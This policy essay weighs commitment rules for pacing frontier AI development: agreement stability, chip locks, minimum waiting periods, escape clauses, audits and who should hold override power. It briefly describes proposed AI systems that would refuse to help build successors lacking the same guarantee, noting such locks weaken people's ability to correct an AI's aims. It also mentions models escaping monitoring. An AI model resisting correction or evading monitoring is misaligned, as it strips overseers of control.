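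Petrie and colleagues built a simple model of when a state would keep an agreement. A rougher calculation shows its main point. If staying in the agreement has a value of 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe has a value of 0, then the value of breaking the agreement is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, times the chance of winning, times the value of victory.

| Chance that the cheat wins | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Value of winning | Value of cheating |
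|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10% | 1.5 | 1.01 |
| 95% | 10% | 1.5 | 1.28 |
| 75% | 30% | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| 75% | 10% | 3 | 2.03 |

The first row uses the limits Petrie and colleagues give for a stable agreement, and the two choices are almost equal. In the second row, other states discover the cheating late, so the cheat is more likely to win and breaking the agreement is the better choice. Better inspection can move a state from the second row towards the first. It makes little difference in the fourth row, where leaders believe winning would be worth three times as much as sharing power.

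Intrusive inspection has some precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. For AI, inspectors could watch large data centres and, as a last resort, confirm that the chips were switched off. But once a dangerous model exists, AI is harder to inspect than missiles. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. A model that needed tens of thousands of chips to train may run on only a few. An agreement that takes effect before anyone trains a dangerous model therefore needs much less inspection than one made afterwards.

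Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince an adversary that it would not use overwhelming power gained through AI to threaten the adversary's survival. This promise would be even harder to keep. If the United States were about to gain such power, the adversary might attack first out of fear. Ordinary penalties might fail to reassure it, because a country that dominated the world would care less about its reputation and could easily afford to lose any money it had put up as security. The dominant country's intentions might also change under a new government or because of the power itself.

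The strongest reassurance would be to remove the option of such an attack, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help with one. But those systems will help build their successors, which might not refuse. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could also refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same guarantee.

Small risks of failure would compound over generations. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of passing the guarantee on intact, the guarantee would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations. With a 99 percent chance each time, that would rise to about 90 percent. Developers cannot yet make even one generation refuse reliably, and the adversary would also have to be sure that no secret system lacked the guarantee. Patell and Guest accept that this would be extremely difficult. They are more hopeful about providing partial reassurance,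 which may be enough to dissuade a government from war if it is unsure whether it faces a threat.

### The option to stop may expire

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development while they wait for better evidence that restraint is needed. A state that refuses inspections can change its mind, but nobody can undo the discovery of a more efficient training method or recall a model whose weights are public. The last safe moment to act may also pass unnoticed, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or what a new model will be able to do.

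He therefore recommends steps that stop short of a pause. Governments would track chips, keep chip production concentrated among a few producers, fund research on monitoring and require developers to report what their models can do. His argument is good for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as a chip register, because they would be useful under many policies. It is weaker for chips that stop working unless their location is verified, or for steering small buyers towards renting from large cloud companies, because those steps would give a few governments and companies more power over everyone else's computing even if a pause never came.

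### When the lock works too well

Petrie and colleagues recognise that a worldwide system for controlling chips could be abused, and suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule. That would make it harder for one government to use the system against its opponents, but also harder to correct a bad rule, since any of those states could block the change.

A mistake in an unbreakable commitment could make the world less safe as well as less free. A limit on training that looked wise when it was set might within months stop a developer from replacing a flawed model with a safer one. Permanent permissions carry a similar risk. Petrie and colleagues consider letting chips run approved models forever, so that no authority could switch off all of a person's computing, but warn that people may discover a model's dangers only long after its release. The guarantees that Patell and Guest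 describe could also preserve badly chosen principles, and would by design weaken people's ability to correct an AI system's aims.

Fixed terms limit the damage from a mistaken commitment, but giving rivals advance warning makes the mistake slower to correct. Suppose a company locks its chips for twelve months and renews only when the term ends. If it discovers a mistake at a random moment, it will wait six months on average before it can drop the rule. If it always renews three months early, so that rivals have time to react if it decides not to renew, the average wait rises to nine months.

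## How strict should a rule be, and who should be able to override it?

A chip lock that holds a company to a mistaken rule for nine months is too rigid, but a policy that the company can rewrite at will gives outsiders little assurance. Economists have studied this tradeoff mainly in pensions and central banking. They usually recommend setting either a minimum or a maximum, but not both. For example, savers must put away a minimum amount but may save more, and a central bank may choose any inflation rate below a cap.

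For AI, the equivalent is a waiting period that a developer may lengthen but not shorten. The best minimum depends on how strongly the developer is tempted to hurry and on how much it knows that outsiders don't. Even a well-chosen minimum will sometimes be wrong, so someone needs the power to override it, and whoever has that power can misuse it.

### Temptation and private knowledge

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a person who will learn next year how badly they need money, but who will also be tempted to overspend. Looking ahead, the person values the outcome as

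θU(c) + W(k)

where c is spending, k is savings and θ measures how urgent the spending is. When the time comes, the same person maximises θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1, and so gives savings too little weight. If a bank could observe θ, the person could sign a contract that fixed the right spending for every level of need. Only the person can observe it, so a rule loose enough for a real emergency also leaves room for temptation.

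Amador and colleagues find that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings, and that nothing more complicated does better under a condition that many distributions of need satisfy. A minimum helps because it blocks the largest requests, which exceed any real need. Suppose that β is 0.8 and that real need never exceeds 1.5. A person whose need is 1.3 will behave like someone whose need is 1.3/0.8, or about 1.6. Nobody's need is that high, so the rule can block the request without turning away a genuine case. The best minimum goes a little further and also blocks some requests that might be genuine, and it rises as temptation grows.

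The same mathematics applies to people whose choices harm others, which is closer to an AI developer's position. The developer may understand its own interests and still hurry, because other people would bear much of the harm.

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, reach a similar result for a central bank. The bank knows more about the economy than the public does and faces the temptation that Kydland and Prescott described. The best rule is a cap on inflation. The cap gets lower as the temptation gets stronger, until the bank has no discretion left. Under a technical condition, the best cap does not depend on what the bank did or claimed in earlier years, so the rule can stay simple.

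In the 2004 version of the paper, Athey and colleagues add that a central bank with no special knowledge should have no discretion, because society could choose the best policy just as easily. AI developers have special knowledge of their own models, but their case for discretion weakens as embedded evaluators learn more about those models.

### A waiting period in numbers

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the right delay for a new model is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 90 days. The developer knows the right delay but always waits 30 days less. When the right delay is under 30 days, this means starting work with an unfinished version before training ends. The loss is the square of the error in days, so an error of 20 days is four times as bad as an error of 10.

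A developer with full discretion is always wrong by 30 days, and the loss is 900. A fixed delay of 50 days removes the temptation but doesn't use what the developer knows. Its average loss is 80²/12, or about 533.

A 40-day minimum does better than either. It binds whenever the right delay is under 70 days, which is three-quarters of the time. The delay is then anywhere from 30 days too long to 30 days too short, and the average loss is 60²/12 = 300. In the remaining quarter, the developer waits 30 days too few, as usual, and the loss is 900. The overall average is 450.

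| Days the developer takes off | Loss with full discretion | Loss with a fixed 50 days | Best minimum | Loss with that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 225 | 533 | 25 days | 169 |
| 30 | 900 | 533 | 40 days | 450 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 533 | 50 days | 533 |

Full discretion does less harm than a fixed rule if the developer shortens the waiting period by only 15 days. The two are equally harmful if the developer shortens it by about 23 days.

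To find the best minimum, let a be the shortest right delay, b the number of days the developer takes off and m the minimum. The minimum binds when the right delay is between a and m + b. Raising m by one day lengthens the wait in all those cases and changes nothing in the others. The extra day helps if the right delay is longer than m and hurts if it is shorter. These effects balance when m equals the average right delay in the cases where it binds:

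m = (a + m + b)/2, so m = a + b

The best minimum delay is therefore the shortest right delay plus the developer's bias. The rule in Amador and colleagues' model meets a similar condition. Once the bias reaches 40 days, the minimum binds in every case, so it works the same as the fixed 50-day rule.

Lawmakers would have to guess the bias, and guessing too low is safer than guessing too high. If a developer cuts 30 days, a 25-day minimum results in a loss of about 520, compared with 900 with no rule. If a developer cuts 15 days, a 40-day minimum results in a loss of 225, the same as with no rule.

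That conclusion assumes that a day too long is as bad as a day too short. If delays that are too short count four times as much, the best minimum for the 15-day bias rises from 25 days to 40, and the best rule for the 30-day bias becomes a fixed delay of about 63 days. So people who agree about how biased a developer is can still disagree about whether it should wait 14 days or 90.

The illustration also assumes that some delay of 90 days or less is enough, which the mathematician Olle Häggström disputes. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the 14-day wait slows the car from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He wants the car to stop. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of full recursive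 self-improvement and the point he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. If he is right about the danger, adjusting the minimum is of little use.

### Paying to get out

Sometimes a rule is wrong by much more than its designers expected. A developer might need its newest model at once to repair a flaw that attackers are already using. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann analysed an escape clause for such cases, which lets someone override a commitment but penalises them for doing so. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This keeps inflation low in normal years, but the banker does too little to help when a shock hits the economy. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does. The benefit of dismissal outweighs the penalty only when a shock is extreme,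 and the banker then gives way to avoid being dismissed.

The fine for overriding a rule has to be high enough to deter ordinary temptation and low enough to permit action in an emergency. For AI developers, there may be no such amount. Being first with a breakthrough model could be worth billions of dollars to a company, while an emergency repair might mainly protect other people. If so, any fine the company would pay to make the repair is one it would also pay to launch the model.

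In the illustration, letting a developer pay to override the rule never helps, because a developer that chooses for itself is always wrong by 30 days and the 40-day minimum is never wrong by more than that. A paid exit makes sense only for events outside the range the rule was designed for. Athey and colleagues think everyone accepts the need for opt-outs in such rare cases.

Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, corrected two of Amador and colleagues' results by showing that the best rule can include "money burning", in which people have to waste something, with no benefit to anyone, to get more freedom. Even the people in greatest need may have to do this.

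When commitments are voluntary, a very high penalty for breaking them can discourage people from making them. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, identify the consequences of breaking a promise as a key reason governments avoid strong commitments about their currencies. An AI company may likewise choose a short waiting period, or none, if it expects severe consequences for breaking it.

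### Proving the case for an exception

A rule could instead require a developer to prove that it deserves an exception. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds an audit that reveals the truth at a cost. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. People choose freely within the limit, and anyone for whom it is badly wrong can ask for an audit and get the treatment that suits their case. Auditing everyone is never best, however cheap it is. If audits are more expensive, it can be better to audit only the middling cases, but the rule-maker then has to stand by some decisions that look wrong once the facts are known. If the rule-maker can't do that, the limit with an escape clause is best whenever audits are worth using.

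Suppose an audit in the illustration adds a loss of 100, the same as an error of 10 days. The best rule of this kind is then an 80-day minimum, with an exception that lets a developer wait only as long as its model needs if an audit shows that 70 days or fewer would be enough. The average loss, including the audits, falls from 450 to about 83. Although the minimum doubles from 40 days to 80, a developer whose model needs only 20 days now waits 20 instead of 40.

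Trade and budget rules already allow exceptions under set conditions. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how members of the World Trade Organization may set any tariff below an agreed cap but must justify going above it. Germany's limit on government borrowing has an exception for natural disasters and other emergencies outside the government's control. Halac and Yared note that parliament must approve its use, along with a plan for repaying the extra debt. An AI law could similarly require a developer that took 20 days off one waiting period in an emergency to add them to the next, which would make falsely claiming an emergency much less attractive.

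However, a full audit of a frontier model takes considerable resources, and one as long as METR's investigation of Anthropic would take longer than most of the waits it was meant to shorten. In the illustration, an audited exit has no benefit once the audit is as burdensome as a 30-day error. For now, such an exit would suit narrow claims that an evaluator can check in a day or two, such as a claim that a developer is using the model only to repair a named flaw.

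### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) offers another way to think about strictness, which is to distinguish laws by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide in advance what a rule requires, such as driving no faster than 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as driving at a reasonable speed, a court decides afterwards what the law required. Kaplow treats this as separate from how complex a law is. "Wait until the model is safe" is a simple standard, while a table of waiting periods for fifty different test scores would be a complex rule.

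A good rule takes a lot of work to write, which is worthwhile if the rule applies to many similar cases. A standard leaves that work to the people who later have to follow or apply it. Developers release only a few dozen frontier models a year, and each is new in some way, which favours standards. But a judge who applies a standard after a model's release can't recall published weights or undo the model's contribution to its successor, so at least part of the law has to be a rule.

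Amodei's proposals include both a rule, the 60-day wait, and a standard. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, another of his principles would block the training or deployment of models that gained capability without matching gains in safety and security. This is a standard because there is no common unit for comparing those gains, so a developer could not know whether its model complied until a regulator had decided.

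### Where discretion survives

Even a fixed number of days leaves someone to decide when the count applies, as Anthropic does under its own 14-day rule.

Under the law Amodei proposes, the trigger would instead be a "significantly more capable" model, according to Parekh's summary. Suppose "significantly" meant 10 percent better on some index. A company could then train five models, each 4 percent better than the last, and gain about 22 percent without ever having to wait. Congress could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that had completed a waiting period. The third model would then be about 12 percent better and would have to wait.

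Someone also has to judge the evidence. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards while it was unsure whether its model needed them, but a less cautious company could have treated the same doubt as permission to go ahead without them. A law can remove this choice by specifying what happens when test results are unclear. Discretion over the quality of the tests is harder to remove. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports making companies publish audited risk assessments but asks who will decide whether they are good enough. thezvi also doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game.

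Exemptions give a company another way around the rule. US health officials could exempt paused virus projects that were "urgently necessary", and they eventually exempted nearly half. "Safety work" is at least as easy to stretch. A limit on total exempt work would help. If a company could use at most 5 percent of a new model's computing time for exempt work during the wait, it would still choose the projects, but it couldn't exempt most of its research.

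A company can also change the rule. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released its first ASL-3 model with a policy that included capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention that the promise had been removed, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

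Anthropic didn't need an exception in this case because it had already amended the promise. If amending a rule is easier than overriding it, a company under pressure will amend it. Strict override conditions therefore do little unless amendments also need outside approval or take effect only after a delay.

### Who should hold the override?

Whoever decides on an exception needs to understand the model, have no stake in the decision, and act in time for it to matter. None of the likely candidates meets all three requirements.

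| Holder | Information | Incentive | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | The most, if managers share it | Pressure from investors and competition | Hours or days |
| Government agency | What the law lets it demand | More blame for a disaster than for a needless delay; political pressure | Days in an emergency; months if short of staff |
| Court | What the two sides present | Little stake in the result | Days for a temporary order; months or years for a final one |
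| Independent evaluator | A lot, if it works inside the company | May depend on the company for access or future work | Days |

A board can have the formal power to act and still be unable to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and agreed to take him back within five days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave. The dispute was about his honesty with the board, not a particular model. A board that tried to stop a valuable launch could face a similar revolt.

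An agency is less exposed to that pressure, but it may act without explaining itself, as the Commerce Department did when it ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026. David Sacks worries more about delay. In posts quoted by Fortune (2026), he compared a new AI regulator to the DMV, the American vehicle-licensing offices notorious for their queues, and predicted that models would pile up waiting for approval. His objection is strong against a licence that every model needs, but much weaker against an agency that acts only in exceptional cases, because all the other models can proceed when their minimum wait ends.

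Of the four, courts are the best at resisting pressure from companies and politicians but the least able to judge whether a model can escape its monitoring. A full case could also take longer than several generations of models. An evaluator working inside the company could spot the problem first, but few people would accept a private organisation having the power to stop a company indefinitely, especially if the company can decline to invite it back.

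The powers can be divided to suit each body's strengths and limit the harm its weaknesses could do. An embedded evaluator could extend a wait by a week on its own authority, which would give the agency time to examine the problem. The agency could add a longer extension, and anything beyond that would need a court's approval.

### Limits on the override

It also helps if a developer can lengthen a wait on its own but not shorten it. Developers are tempted to hurry, so people can generally believe them when they ask for more time. Anthropic can change its 14-day wait in either direction, and it could strengthen the commitment by promising not to shorten the wait without an outsider's consent.

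A regulator, by contrast, is tempted to delay too long, because the public will blame it for a disaster but hardly notice a model that arrives late. The delay it can impose therefore needs a maximum. In the illustration, a regulator that knew the right delay but always added 15 days should have a limit of 75 days, which is the longest right delay (90 days) minus its bias. This is a reason to limit the agency extension in Amodei's proposal and to let a court decide in the rare case that needs longer.

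Requiring written reasons is a milder check. Athey and colleagues suggest letting a central bank with no special knowledge depart widely from a simple rule only if it explains why. Since 1997, the governor of the Bank of England has had a similar duty to write an open letter to the finance minister whenever inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. The public learns from these letters what the Bank thinks went wrong, but the requirement did not stop inflation from passing 11 percent in 2022. The letters are easy to write when the governor can point to something outside the Bank's control, such as energy prices, and an AI company could usually point to its rivals in the same way.

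Having to give reasons has more effect when someone else can reject them. An American federal judge who issues an emergency order without hearing the other side must explain what harm it prevents and why the order couldn't wait. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good cause to extend it or the other side agrees to an extension. If the Commerce Department had needed to meet those conditions in June, Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, and the department would have had to defend its evidence within two weeks.

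When an exemption from a waiting period expires, a company has to ask for another one, but when the rule itself expires, the company is free of it without having to persuade anyone. The US ban on certain semi-automatic rifles ended this way in 2004, when its ten-year term ran out and Congress did not renew it. An AI law with a computation threshold will need revision within a few years, but Congress could provide for that without an expiry date by requiring a review by a fixed date and keeping the old threshold in force until it agrees on a new one.
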